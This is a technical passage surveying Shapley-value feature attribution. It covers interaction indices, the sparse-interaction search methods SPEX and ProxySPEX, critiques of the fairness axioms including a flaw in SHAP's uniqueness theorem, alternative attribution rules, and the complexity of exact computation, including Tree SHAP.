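When a model has interactions, an explanation can score sets of features as well as single ones. Scoring every subset of n features would produce 2ⁿ coefficients, so the analyst picks a maximum set size ℓ and must then decide how to handle the coefficients of larger sets. The usual four axioms no longer determine this choice. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) points out that when ℓ is 2 or more, many different indices satisfy the natural extensions of all four.

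The main indices start from the joint effect of a pair i, j on a coalition T, which is

v(T with both) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T).

This is how much more i adds to T when j is already there. A similar formula with alternating signs covers larger sets.

- The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced in 1999, averages the joint effect over all coalitions of the other players, with equal total weight for each size of coalition. For single features it equals the Shapley value. It gives up efficiency, since the single shares already add up to the whole output and the scores for pairs come on top.
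- The Shapley-Taylor index comes from Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019). Sets smaller than ℓ keep their exact Möbius coefficients. For sets of size ℓ, the index averages the joint effect over all orders of joining, measured at the moment when the first member joins. It preserves efficiency by splitting the coefficient of each larger set equally among its subsets of size ℓ.
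- The Faithful Shapley Interaction index, or Faith-Shap, consists of the scores that best reproduce v(S) across all coalitions when one adds up the scores of the subsets of S. It minimises a weighted squared error, with the largest weights on very small and very large coalitions, and must match the empty and full coalitions exactly. It preserves efficiency, and with ℓ = 1 it gives the Shapley value.

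The product of three zero-mean features shows how they differ. With ℓ = 2, each index has to express a three-way interaction of size 1 without a score for the set of three:

| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/3 | none | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

Every coalition except the full one has a true value of 0. The Shapley-Taylor scores predict this correctly for single features but predict 1/3 for each pair. The Faith-Shap predictions are off by 1/6 for all six of these coalitions, so their total squared error is half as large. But Faith-Shap gives each feature a negative score, although no feature lowers the value of any coalition.

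Tsai and colleagues argue for their index, Faith-Shap, with a game of 11 workers. A lone worker produces nothing. In a larger group, each worker adds 1 unit and each pair loses 0.1 to friction. Faith-Shap gives each worker 0.95 and each pair about −0.09, close to the 1 and −0.1 that define the game. Shapley-Taylor gives each worker 0 and each pair 0.1, so friction appears as a benefit. If each pair loses 0.2 instead, the full group produces nothing, and every Shapley-Taylor score is 0.

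This is a good argument for Faith-Shap if the scores are meant to predict how groups of different sizes perform. It is weaker if the scores are meant to show what each worker can do alone, because Shapley-Taylor's score of zero is exact in that case.

### Exact calculation for small tables

The number of feature sets is a more serious obstacle. Ten features form 45 pairs, but a text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three, so examining each one soon becomes impractical.

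*TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) speeds up the exact calculation of Faith-Shap for small numbers of features. Its algorithm starts from a table of all the coalition values and goes through the features one at a time. For each feature, it takes every value with that feature present and subtracts the matching value without it. After the last feature, the table contains the Möbius coefficients.

The algorithm then has to redistribute the coefficients of sets larger than ℓ. How much of a set T's coefficient goes to a smaller set S depends only on the sizes of the two sets. The algorithm can therefore go through the features in order while keeping two running counts, instead of treating every combination of S and T separately. Kim and Lee express this calculation as a tensor train, a chain of small tables that replaces a single table that would have about a trillion entries for 20 features.

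On census data with 14 features and ℓ = 3, Kim and Lee's method took 25 milliseconds, compared with 2 seconds for the existing software package SHAP-IQ and 7 seconds for the direct formula. The results were the same apart from rounding. With 16 features SHAP-IQ ran out of memory, while the new method handled 20 features in 8 seconds. But the method still requires all the coalition values as input. For 20 features there are more than a million, and Kim and Lee estimated each by averaging over 100 rows of data. They put the practical limit at about 25 features, which is enough for many tables but only for very short texts.

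### Searching for a few large interactions

Longer inputs require an assumption about the model. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) assumes that interactions are sparse, meaning that a small number of them account for most of the output. In the paper's motivating example, "Her acting never fails to impress", a method that scores only single words gives "never" and "fails" positive scores, and a reader might conclude that the model treats "fails" as positive by itself. SPEX instead reports the interaction between the two words.

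SPEX uses Fourier coefficients rather than Möbius coefficients. Each coefficient corresponds to a set of features, and the model's output is the sum of all the coefficients, each added if an even number of the features in its set are present and subtracted if the number is odd. For 10 + 4a + 2b + 6ab, the coefficients are 14.5 for the empty set, −3.5 for a, −2.5 for b and 1.5 for the pair. With both features present, the output is 14.5 + 3.5 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 22. These coefficients are enough to calculate the Möbius coefficients and all the indices above. Fourier coefficients are less sensitive to noise, because small errors in the model's outputs remain small, whereas they can grow in Möbius coefficients.

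The search has four steps:

1. SPEX runs the model on 256 versions of the input, each with a different selection of words masked. It builds these selections from random patterns so that every Fourier coefficient falls into one of 256 groups, and the outputs reveal the total of each group. If few coefficients are large, many groups contain just one large coefficient. SPEX uses three independent sets of patterns.
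2. It repeats these runs with certain words switched from masked to unmasked or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign whenever an odd number of its features switch. Over 21 to 56 rounds, depending on the length of the input, each large coefficient produces a pattern of signs that identifies its features.
3. It decodes the patterns. The switches follow an error-correcting code of the kind engineers use to recover messages from noisy channels, so SPEX can often identify the features even if smaller coefficients have corrupted some of the signs.
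4. It subtracts each coefficient it has found from the group totals, which may expose others, and continues until it finds no more.

This took about 16,000 model calls for inputs of around 10 features and 43,000 for inputs of 1,000 to 2,000. Inputs a hundred times longer needed less than three times as many calls.

Kang and colleagues tested how well the coefficients predict the model's output on 10,000 new random masks per input. They measured this with R², the share of the variation in the output that the coefficients account for. In the sentiment task, a small language model rated film reviews. In DROP and HotpotQA, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered questions about passages of text.

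| Task and length of input | SPEX | Best method without interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Sentiment, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |

SHAP did far worse, with an R² of −17 on the longest reviews. A negative value means its predictions were worse than always guessing the average. This isn't a fair measure of SHAP, because Shapley values only have to add up correctly for the full input, but it does show that their sum is a poor predictor of the model's output when many words are missing. On inputs short enough for an exhaustive search, SPEX was about as accurate as the best interaction indices, and unlike them it still works on longer inputs.

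Random masks hide about half of the words, so R² mostly measures how the model handles heavily masked text. Two other tests are closer to what a user wants to know. People labelled the sentences needed to answer each HotpotQA question, and SPEX recovered more of them than third-order Faith-Shap did. In one case with 128 sentences, SPEX's top three-way interaction was exactly the three labelled sentences.

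The other test used a trick version of the trolley problem where the trolley is heading away from the people. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, a harmless remark about not having stretched. Deleting that sentence raised the accuracy to 20.8%. A single example is weak evidence, but the explanation identified an unexpected source of error and the experiment supported it.

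### Using fewer model calls

Tens of thousands of calls per explanation are too many for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number by also assuming that interactions are hierarchical. If three words matter together, some of the pairs and single words among them usually matter too. To check this, they took the sets of features with the largest Fourier coefficients that SPEX had found in sentiment and image-captioning tasks, and removed one feature at a time from each set. More than 80% of the time, the smaller set also had one of the largest coefficients.

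ProxySPEX runs the language model on randomly masked inputs and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the output from the mask. Gradient-boosted trees are sums of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They suit hierarchical functions because a tree builds up interactions step by step, splitting on one word and then on another. ProxySPEX then calculates the Fourier coefficients of the trees exactly, without further calls to the language model, and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. A final regression on the same data can refine the values of the coefficients it keeps.

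For an input of 100 features, Butler and colleagues tried between 1,300 and 5,300 model calls, whereas SPEX would need about 20,000. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than a linear model. It matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the calls. Because training the trees also takes time, it was only about three times as fast as SPEX for the sentiment model and five times as fast for a larger image-and-text model.

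### When interactions are not sparse

Sparsity is plausible when the output depends mostly on small groups of words, such as a negation and its verb. The benchmarks suit this assumption because every HotpotQA question in the SPEX tests needs information from at most three sentences. Suppose an answer is correct only if ten facts are all in the prompt. This can be written with a single Möbius coefficient, but the Fourier sum has 1,024 coefficients of size 1/1,024, and none stands out. Random masks don't help much, since only one in 1,024 leaves all ten facts visible. With three facts there are eight coefficients of size 1/8, which are much easier to find.

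The tests give weaker support for sparsity in long inputs than in short ones, because a short list of coefficients is evidence of sparsity only if it also predicts the output well. SPEX found an average of 370 coefficients in the shortest reviews and 82 in the longest, but R² fell from 1.00 to 0.71. Long reviews may have fewer large interactions, or SPEX may have missed many small ones.

ProxySPEX can fail even when sparsity holds. Butler and colleagues constructed functions from ten random sets of five features, with no effects from smaller sets, and its boosted trees performed poorly on them. Bordt and von Luxburg found a related problem with a checkerboard function, whose output depends on several features jointly but not on any smaller group of them. They could estimate a three-way interaction precisely, but with seven features they could only detect the interaction, not measure it accurately,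 even with a million samples. Smaller samples also produced lower-order effects that did not exist, and in a list of interactions such errors could be mistaken for simple, believable findings.

Users can detect many of these failures by checking R² on new masks. The R² of 0.48 on DROP passages of 256 to 511 words means that the listed interactions leave more than half of the variation unexplained, which few readers would guess from the list alone.

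### Can people use a list of interactions?

A list of 200 interactions is hard to take in, and the signs are easy to misread. When SPEX explained a model's description of a dog playing with a basketball, different parts of the dog had negative interactions with one another. This was because the parts provided much of the same information, so together they added less than the sum of their separate effects. It didn't mean that they counted against the answer. Both research teams say that people find interactions slow or difficult to interpret and that better visualisations are needed. Their experiments compare the lists with model outputs and human labels, but don't test what readers conclude from them.

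The case for listing interactions is stronger when a computer uses the list. Butler and colleagues treated 96 attention heads (the parts of a language model that pass information between words) as players and looked for heads they could remove. The model answered history questions more accurately after they removed heads chosen with ProxySPEX than after they removed heads chosen with a linear method, which ignores that one head may duplicate another.

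Researchers should test these methods on tasks that require many facts at once and measure how often they miss an interaction despite a good R². They should also give some people an ordinary attribution and others a short list of interactions, then ask both groups to predict how the output changes when particular words are removed.

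## Whether the fairness axioms suit explanation

The Shapley value splits an interaction equally because symmetry and additivity require it, so the split is only as well justified as those axioms. The usual argument for SHAP is that explanations should satisfy all four axioms and only the Shapley value does, so explanations should consist of Shapley values. The uniqueness claim is a theorem, though the version published with SHAP contains a mistake. The claim that explanations should satisfy the axioms is harder to support, and Shapley's own work doesn't support it because it was about dividing payoffs.

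Even a successful argument about the axioms would leave the choice of value function open, and no rule can make up for a bad choice, according to *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025).

### Efficiency, symmetry and null players

The efficiency axiom requires that a group of workers be paid exactly what it earned. A prediction is not money to be divided, so the axiom needs another justification when the players are features. Il Idrissi and colleagues say that efficiency ties the shares to a definite quantity, such as a prediction or its variance, and consider it the critical axiom for explanation. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, see no reason why importance should add up when features interact.

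Efficiency also guarantees less than readers may expect, because it constrains only the sum of the shares across all features. If a model multiplies three zero-mean features, the shares of any two add up to two-thirds of the output, even though those two produce nothing without the third.

Symmetry is fair between people because two workers who contribute equally have a claim to equal pay, but features have no such claim. Symmetry is still a sensible default when the analyst has no reason to favour one feature over another, but sometimes there is a reason. For example, Frye and colleagues drop the axiom so that a cause can receive credit ahead of its effects. They describe the four axioms as often too restrictive for explaining models.

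The null-player axiom, which looks the least controversial, guarantees zero credit only to features that add nothing to any coalition. A feature that the outcome doesn't depend on can still get credit if it is correlated with one that the outcome does depend on. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) considers two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.6 and an outcome that depends only on the first. Let v(S) be the proportion of variance that the features in S explain. Like the copied bit in the earlier example, the second feature isn't a null player, because it is worth 0.36 alone. It adds nothing once the first is known, so its Shapley value is the average of 0.36 and 0, which is 0.18.

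Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose instead that a feature should have zero importance exactly when it adds no information about the outcome to what the other features carry. The second feature then gets zero, as someone looking for the true predictors would want. But if the table contains two exact copies of a useful feature, neither adds anything to the other, so both would get zero. Reyero Lobo and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others. Near-copies are still a problem for anyone who wants to know whether the information they share matters.

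### Adding two games together

Additivity is easy to defend for payoffs. If the same people do two unrelated jobs, each person should get the same total whether they are paid for the jobs together or separately. Some sums of games are just as natural in explanation, such as the sum of the games for the separate trees in a boosted-tree model. The interventional game is an average of baseline games, and additivity makes its shares the average of the baseline shares.

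Other sums are harder to interpret. Suppose a model scores two loan applicants, Anna and Ben. In the sum of their games, the value of the coalition of age and income is Anna's score plus Ben's when the model is given only their ages and incomes. A bank may care about that total, but it is irrelevant to why Anna got her score. Whether games add up can also depend on the units. If a classifier adds its trees' outputs in log-odds, the resulting probability isn't a sum of contributions from each tree, so the features' shares in each tree can't simply be added to explain it.

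Kumar and colleagues doubt that the sum of two games means much. They cite the game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, who called the additivity axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two," symmetry and the null-player condition.

In the model f = 10 + 4a + 2b + 6ab, additivity leads to an equal split of the term 6ab, giving 7 to a and 5 to b, even though a alone contributes twice as much as b alone. A rule without additivity could divide all 12 units in the ratio 4 to 2, giving 8 to a and 4 to b. For this game, that division also satisfies efficiency, and it is not obviously a worse explanation.

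However, proportional division has serious faults in general. Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026), in *ESENSC*, give the example of two players who are worth 10 and −9 alone and 15 together. Their individual values add up to 1, so the rule multiplies each by 15, giving 150 and −135.

Kumar and colleagues themselves give an argument for additivity. Without it, a method could give every null player zero and divide the total equally among the other features. For f = 100a + b, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, each feature would get 50.5. With additivity, a gets 100 and b gets 1. Additivity therefore seems necessary for the shares to be informative even for linear models.

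But a condition much weaker than additivity is enough for linear models. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires that a feature that adds the same amount to every coalition receive exactly that amount, and that the other features' shares be the same with or without it. The paper calls this condition consistency, but it differs from Lundberg and Lee's property of the same name. The condition gives 100 and 1 in this example and leaves open how to divide interactions. The defence therefore shows only that additivity would need a replacement if it were dropped.

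### The mistake in SHAP's uniqueness theorem

The Shapley value can also be derived without additivity. In 1985 the economist Peyton Young proved that it is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. Strong monotonicity means that a player's share must not fall if the player contributes at least as much as before to every coalition. Lundberg and Lee relied on Young's theorem, and their consistency property is the counterpart of strong monotonicity for models.

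Strong monotonicity seems more natural than additivity, but it is demanding. If a player's marginal contributions are the same in two games, its share must be the same, even if other players' contributions change. Suppose the term 2b in the example becomes 4b. Feature a still adds 4 when it joins first and 10 when it joins second, so its Shapley value stays at 7. Its proportional share falls from 8 to 7, because b alone now contributes as much as a alone. Readers who want to compare features might prefer a rule that responds to this change.

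Lundberg and Lee left symmetry out of their theorem because they believed that consistency implied it. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, shows that it does not. The counterexample is a rule that removes features from the full input in a fixed order and credits each with the resulting fall in output. Suppose two features each yield 1 alone and yield 3 together. The feature removed first receives 2 and the other receives 1, although they are interchangeable. The rule meets all three of Lundberg and Lee's requirements, so Shapley values are not the only attributions that do.

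The formula printed in their paper is also wrong. In one of van Batenburg's examples, the formula gives two features 1/2 each when there are 2 units to divide. The thesis repairs the theorem by correcting the weights, adding symmetry, and applying both symmetry and consistency only to features present in the input.

The correction doesn't affect Shapley's own theorem, which has symmetry as one of its conditions. It does weaken one argument for SHAP. Any average over the orders in which features can join meets Lundberg and Lee's three requirements, so those requirements can't exclude the asymmetric values of Frye and colleagues. Someone who prefers the Shapley value to these alternatives has to defend symmetry directly.

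### Choosing and ranking features

People often use Shapley values to decide which features to keep. *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021) questions this practice with toy counterexamples in which the axioms can work against that goal. Two similar games, one about a taxi and one about a secret, show how.

Suppose three passengers would pay 3, 7 and 10 if they travelled alone, and a shared taxi costs as much as its longest trip. The Shapley value charges them 1, 3 and 6, which is a reasonable way to split the fare. Now suppose the players are features and the same numbers measure how well they predict. The third feature alone scores 10, as much as all three together. An analyst could therefore drop the other two without making the predictions worse, even though the Shapley value gives them 40% of the credit.

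In the other game, players 2 and 3 are duplicates, worth 7 whether alone or together. Player 1 is worth nothing alone but adds 3 to any group containing at least one of the others. Player 1's Shapley value is 2, and the duplicates get 4 each. An analyst who keeps the two highest-ranked features gets the duplicates, worth 7, while player 1 with either duplicate is worth 10. The analyst can't tell from the individual shares that players 2 and 3 are substitutes.

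A method that looks for the best set of features avoids this mistake. Covert and colleagues found that feature selection methods satisfy counterparts of symmetry and the null-player condition, but they found no counterpart of efficiency or additivity. The properties that carry over are not enough to determine which method to use.

Verdinelli and Wasserman argue more broadly against using Shapley values to measure a feature's importance across a dataset. They ask why the axioms should refer to every subset of features, when most subsets make poor models. They also find the numbers hard to interpret, since a value of 7.2 corresponds to no particular change, and a feature with ten times the value of another isn't necessarily ten times as important. They compare the Shapley value with LOCO (Leave Out COvariates), the increase in prediction error when one feature is omitted.

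Correlation causes trouble for both. Suppose ten features are exact copies with a variance of 1, and the formula for the outcome is the first feature plus noise. LOCO gives every feature zero and the Shapley value gives each 0.1, so neither shows how much the first one matters in the formula. If the outcome is instead the sum of the other nine, the explained variance is 81 and the first feature receives 8.1 despite being absent from the formula. (Verdinelli and Wasserman's printed expression would give it 100, which can't be right when all ten shares must add up to 81.)

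"Feature Importance: A Closer Look at Shapley Values and LOCO" proposes its own axioms. Importance should be zero only if the best prediction doesn't depend on the feature, it should not change with the correlations between features, and in a linear model it should equal the squared coefficient. A modified LOCO, defined as the value LOCO would have if the feature were independent of the rest, satisfies all three. But estimating it requires predictions for combinations of features with little or no data, which made the estimate badly biased in one of the paper's simulations. The paper calls the correction a "Faustian bargain" and recommends a simpler adjustment of LOCO that satisfies only some of its axioms.

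Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that correlation isn't always a distortion. The number of rooms in a house and its floor area contain much of the same information about its price. Discounting both makes sense for someone who wants to know what each measurement adds, but not for someone who wants useful predictors. This seems right, and it applies to Shapley's axioms as well as to Verdinelli and Wasserman's. Verdinelli and Wasserman's objections to the Shapley value don't amount to a general case for LOCO, which gives no credit to either of two interchangeable features, even when the prediction depends on having one of them.

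### Rules that give up an axiom

The earlier example f = A·B, with a column C that duplicates B, is a convenient test. Under the conditional value function, a coalition is worth 1 if it contains A and at least one of B and C, and 0 otherwise. Several alternatives to the Shapley value give these shares:

| Rule | A | B | C | Sum | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 | nothing |
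| Banzhaf value | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 | efficiency |
| Fixed order A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | symmetry |
| ESENSC | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | additivity |
| Egalitarian least core | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | additivity |
| Smallest maximum error | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4/3 | efficiency and additivity |

The Banzhaf value averages a player's marginal contributions over all coalitions of the other players, with equal weight on each coalition. A can join four coalitions and adds 1 to all but the empty one, so its value is 3/4. B and C each add 1 only when they join A alone, so each has a value of 1/4.

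The values total 5/4, which exceeds the output of 1, so they are not shares of it. Dividing them by 5/4 would make them sum to 1, but they would no longer be additive. The Banzhaf value does have a useful property when columns can be split or merged, which is that the value of a merged pair always equals the sum of the two players' separate values. Here B and C together receive 1/2, the same as B received before the copy was added. However, A's value still rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

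The Banzhaf value belongs to a family called semi-values, which keep additivity and symmetry but differ in how they weight coalitions of different sizes. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which other semi-values often did better than the Shapley value on practical tasks.

Il Idrissi and colleagues keep efficiency and relax the other axioms. They describe two large families of attribution rules. The Weber set contains every rule that averages a feature's marginal contributions over the orders in which features can join a coalition, with any probabilities for the orders. The Harsanyi set contains every rule that divides each Möbius coefficient among the members of its coalition, in any non-negative proportions. Both sets include the Shapley value, which results from equal probabilities in the first and equal proportions in the second.

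These families allow a lot of freedom, arguably too much. In the test game, the player who completes the pair receives the whole unit, and that player can be A, B or C depending on the order. The Weber set therefore includes every division of 1 into three non-negative shares. Efficiency may be the most important axiom, but an analyst still needs strong reasons beyond it to choose one of these divisions.

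Il Idrissi and colleagues also discuss proportional marginal effects, which Herin and colleagues introduced in 2024. This rule adapts proportional division to detect features that only appear relevant. For example, f might equal X₁ + X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are independent, each with a variance of 1, and a third feature has a correlation of ρ with X₁. The Shapley value assigns the third feature ρ²/4 of the variance, or 0.16 when ρ = 0.8, and lowers the share of X₁ from 0.5 to 0.34. Proportional marginal effects give 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for any such ρ. These shares are better for finding the features in the formula, but an auditor looking for proxies would want the third feature to have a share.

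### A cheaper rule with its own uniqueness theorem

ESENSC, the rule Hiraki and colleagues proposed, needs only 2n + 2 coalition values instead of 2ⁿ. For each feature, it averages what the feature adds to the empty coalition and what the full coalition loses without it. It then divides any remainder equally among the features for which either number is nonzero.

In the test game, no feature adds anything alone, and A is the only feature whose removal from the full coalition lowers the output. ESENSC therefore gives A 1/2 from the average and the remaining 1/2 as well. B and C get nothing, although the output would be 0 if both were removed. This happens because ESENSC tests B and C one at a time, and when either is removed, the other replaces it. A tiny change in the game can also change the shares sharply. If B alone were worth a very small amount instead of 0, it would qualify for part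 of the remainder, and the shares would jump to about 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B, with C still at 0.

Hiraki and colleagues prove that ESENSC is the only rule that satisfies five axioms when there are n ≥ 4 features. The Shapley value satisfies four of them: efficiency, the null-player condition, an equal split of interactions between pairs when there are no larger ones, and a restriction on how the difference between two features' shares can change from one game to the next. It violates the fifth, which allows at most 2n + 2 coalition values to affect the result.

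This theorem weakens the argument from uniqueness. Two rules are each the only one to satisfy their own list of axioms, so uniqueness alone can't show which to use. One could reject the limit on computation as irrelevant to good explanation, but that means judging an axiom on its merits, and Shapley's axioms need the same scrutiny.

Hiraki and colleagues tested ESENSC on California house prices, using a neural network and boosted trees. Its values were close to the exact Shapley values and compared favourably with widely used approximations. They increased the number of features by adding random noise to the original eight, which enlarged the data without adding real interactions. ESENSC and the Shapley value agree exactly when no interaction involves more than two features, so models with strong larger interactions would be a harder test. Agreement with the Shapley value also can't show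 that ESENSC explains a model better.

### Rules without additivity

Li and colleagues judge a rule by how it ranks features. They add features one at a time, from the highest-ranked to the lowest, and sum the model's outputs along the way. A good ranking raises the output early, so its total is high.

A random search quickly found two four-player games where the Shapley value gives the best possible ranking for each game but the worst possible ranking for their sum. In the summed game, its ranking scores −30, while the best scores 0. Additivity forces this result because each player's share in the summed game must equal the total of that player's shares in the two original games.

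They also prove that changing a game can change which rankings are best without altering its Shapley values. They attribute this to additivity, but any rule that reduces 2ⁿ coalition values to n numbers discards information. Additive rules are distinctive because a change that leaves the attributions the same in one game does so in every game.

Their alternatives approximate the game with a constant plus one number per feature. The rules differ in the power p to which they raise each coalition's error before summing over all coalitions. Setting p = 2 gives the Banzhaf value. Higher powers penalise large errors more, and the limiting case minimises the largest error. They also test the egalitarian least core, an older rule that keeps the efficiency axiom.

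On ten of 12 datasets, the best of six non-additive rules ranked features better than the best of 11 additive ones. Some gains were substantial, such as 2.59 against 1.85 on a letter-recognition task, but others were tiny, such as 3.38 against 3.37 on credit data. Picking the best rule after seeing the results overstates how well both groups perform. The rule with p = 5 beat the Banzhaf value on 11 datasets, which is more persuasive, but no rule was best on every dataset. The test also measures only the order of the features, not whether the sizes of their scores are meaningful.

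### Choosing a rule by its purpose

Fit to a particular question might justify a rule even if uniqueness can't. Kumar and colleagues discuss a beetle whose wings grow long at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. This is the test game, with temperature as A and the mutations as B and C. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that people prefer necessary causes, and for a beetle with both mutations only the temperature is necessary. Shares of 1, 0 and 0 work well for showing which causes are necessary, but they would mislead a breeder who wanted to know whether the mutations matter at all.

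Prediction is another possible purpose. The Shapley and Banzhaf values both give best additive approximations of the game, but under different measures of error. The Banzhaf approximation weights all coalitions equally, while the Shapley approximation must match the empty and full coalitions exactly and gives more weight to coalitions close to them in size. In the test game, the total squared error over the eight coalitions is 1/2 for the Banzhaf value and 2/3 for the Shapley value. But the Banzhaf approximation predicts −1/4 when no feature is present, where the true value is 0, so the better choice depends on which coalitions the reader cares about.

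Reyero Lobo and colleagues recommend defining the quantity that answers the user's question before deciding how to estimate it. Researchers should keep the value function fixed and compare the rules on several stated tasks, such as finding necessary features, choosing a small set of features and predicting the output when features are missing. The comparison should include models with known interactions among three or more features, where the rules are most likely to disagree.

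## The cost of exact computation

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because n features form 2ⁿ coalitions, more than a billion at 30 features, and finding v(S) for each coalition can require many model runs. A baseline value function needs one run per coalition. An interventional one that averages over 100 rows of data needs 100 runs, and a conditional one also needs the distribution of the absent features given the present ones. With 30 features and 100 rows, the full interventional calculation takes more than 100 billion model runs. At a million runs a second, that is about 30 hours for one prediction, and with ten more features it would be about three and a half years.

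Some models have a shortcut, such as linear models, where one multiplication gives a feature's share. Complexity theorists have worked out which other models have shortcuts. They count a method as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield fast methods for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. It is #P-hard if a fast method for it would also yield fast ways to count the solutions to every such problem, which is at least as hard as finding out whether any exist. Most researchers believe that neither kind of problem has a fast method.

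### Independent features

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) proved that, when the features are independent, a model's Shapley values can be computed efficiently if and only if its average output can.

Half of the proof follows from efficiency, because subtracting the sum of the shares from the prediction gives the average output.

The other half relies on the fact that a coalition's weight in the Shapley formula depends only on its size, so it is enough to know the total of v(S) over all coalitions of each size. If we fix each feature at its observed value with probability q and otherwise draw it at random, the average output is a weighted sum of these totals, with known weights that depend on q. Repeating this for n + 1 values of q gives n + 1 equations, which determine the n + 1 totals.

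Suppose a and b are independent fair bits in the earlier example, f = 10 + 4a + 2b + 6ab. At a = b = 1, the value is 14.5 with neither feature present, 18 with a alone, 17 with b alone and 22 with both, so the totals by coalition size are 14.5, 35 and 22. With q = 1/2, all four coalitions are equally likely, and the average output is (14.5 + 35 + 22)/4 = 17.875. Two other values of q would supply the remaining equations. Finding a's share requires applying the method to the model with a set to 1 and again with a set to 0.

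The average output of a linear regression, decision tree or sum of trees is easy to compute, so its Shapley values are too. Logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the features through an S-shaped curve to produce a probability, is a surprising exception. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that computing its average output is #P-hard even if every feature is a fair coin flip.

Their proof uses the problem of counting the ways to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, three bits can indicate which numbers are in the first group. A logistic regression with very large weights can return almost 1 if the first group adds up to more than 3, which is half of the total, and almost 0 otherwise. Three of the eight possible groups add up to more than 3, so the average output is about 3/8. In every unequal split, one group is above half and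 the other is below, so the number of groups that add up to exactly half is 8 − 2 × 3 = 2, namely {3} and {1, 2}. Anyone who could quickly compute the average output could therefore quickly count the equal splits of any list.

The difficulty of computing exact Shapley values depends on which output the analyst explains. In logistic regression, the computation is hard for the probability but easy for the log-odds, because the log-odds are a linear function of the features.

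### Dependent features

Under the conditional value function, dependence between features can make even a trivial model computationally hard to explain. Van den Broeck and colleagues consider a naive Bayes distribution, in which all other features are independent once one feature is known, as symptoms might be once we know whether a patient has a disease. Even if the model only returns whether the patient has the disease, deciding whether the disease's own attribution exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard.

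The share depends on how well each set of symptoms predicts the disease. In a naive Bayes distribution, that prediction is a logistic function of the summed evidence from the symptoms, so computing the share again involves the number-splitting problem. Simplifying the model can't help because it is already as simple as possible.

Analysts often use the data itself as the distribution, so that v(S) is the model's average output over the rows that match the input on the features in S. Computing one v(S) takes a single pass through the table, but computing the Shapley values is #P-hard, even for a model that only returns the value of one feature. The difficulty comes entirely from the number of coalitions, each of which may match a different set of rows.

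### How Tree SHAP avoids enumeration

Exact computation has had its main practical success with models built from decision trees. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes a model that predicts mortality from 79 health measurements by adding up the outputs of 6,765 trees. There are about 6 × 10²³ coalitions of 79 features, but no tree is more than four splits deep, so no path through a tree involves more than four features. Additivity allows each tree to be handled separately.

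*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced the Tree SHAP algorithm. To value a coalition of features, the algorithm sends the input down the tree, following the input's own branch at each split on a feature in the coalition. At other splits, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that went that way. The coalition's value is the weighted average of the values at the leaves it reaches.

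Suppose the path to the input's own leaf tests age, income and debt, and that half of the rows pass the test on age, half the test on income and a quarter the test on debt. With all three features absent, the leaf's weight is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16, and each present feature replaces its fraction with 1. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) explains how a later version of the algorithm uses polynomials to sum such products. Here the polynomial is

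(1/2 + y)(1/2 + y)(1/4 + y) = 1/16 + (1/2)y + (5/4)y² + y³.

The exponent of y is the number of present features, so 5/4 is the leaf's total weight over the three coalitions of size two. For a path with 20 features, 20 multiplications of this kind replace a sum over about a million coalitions.

To find debt's share, the algorithm removes debt's factor, which leaves 1/4 + y + y². Weighting the coefficients 1/4, 1 and 1 by the Shapley weights 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 gives a sum of 7/12. Including debt raises its factor by 3/4, from 1/4 to 1, so debt receives 7/12 × 3/4 = 7/16 of the leaf's value. Age and income receive 4/16 each. The shares add up to 15/16, which equals the rise in the leaf's weight from 1/16 to 1.

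For T trees with up to L leaves and depth D, the running time of Tree SHAP grows as T × L × D², whereas that of direct enumeration over M features grows as T × L × 2ᴹ. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction by 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features in 0.08 seconds. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) later reduced the factor D² to D.

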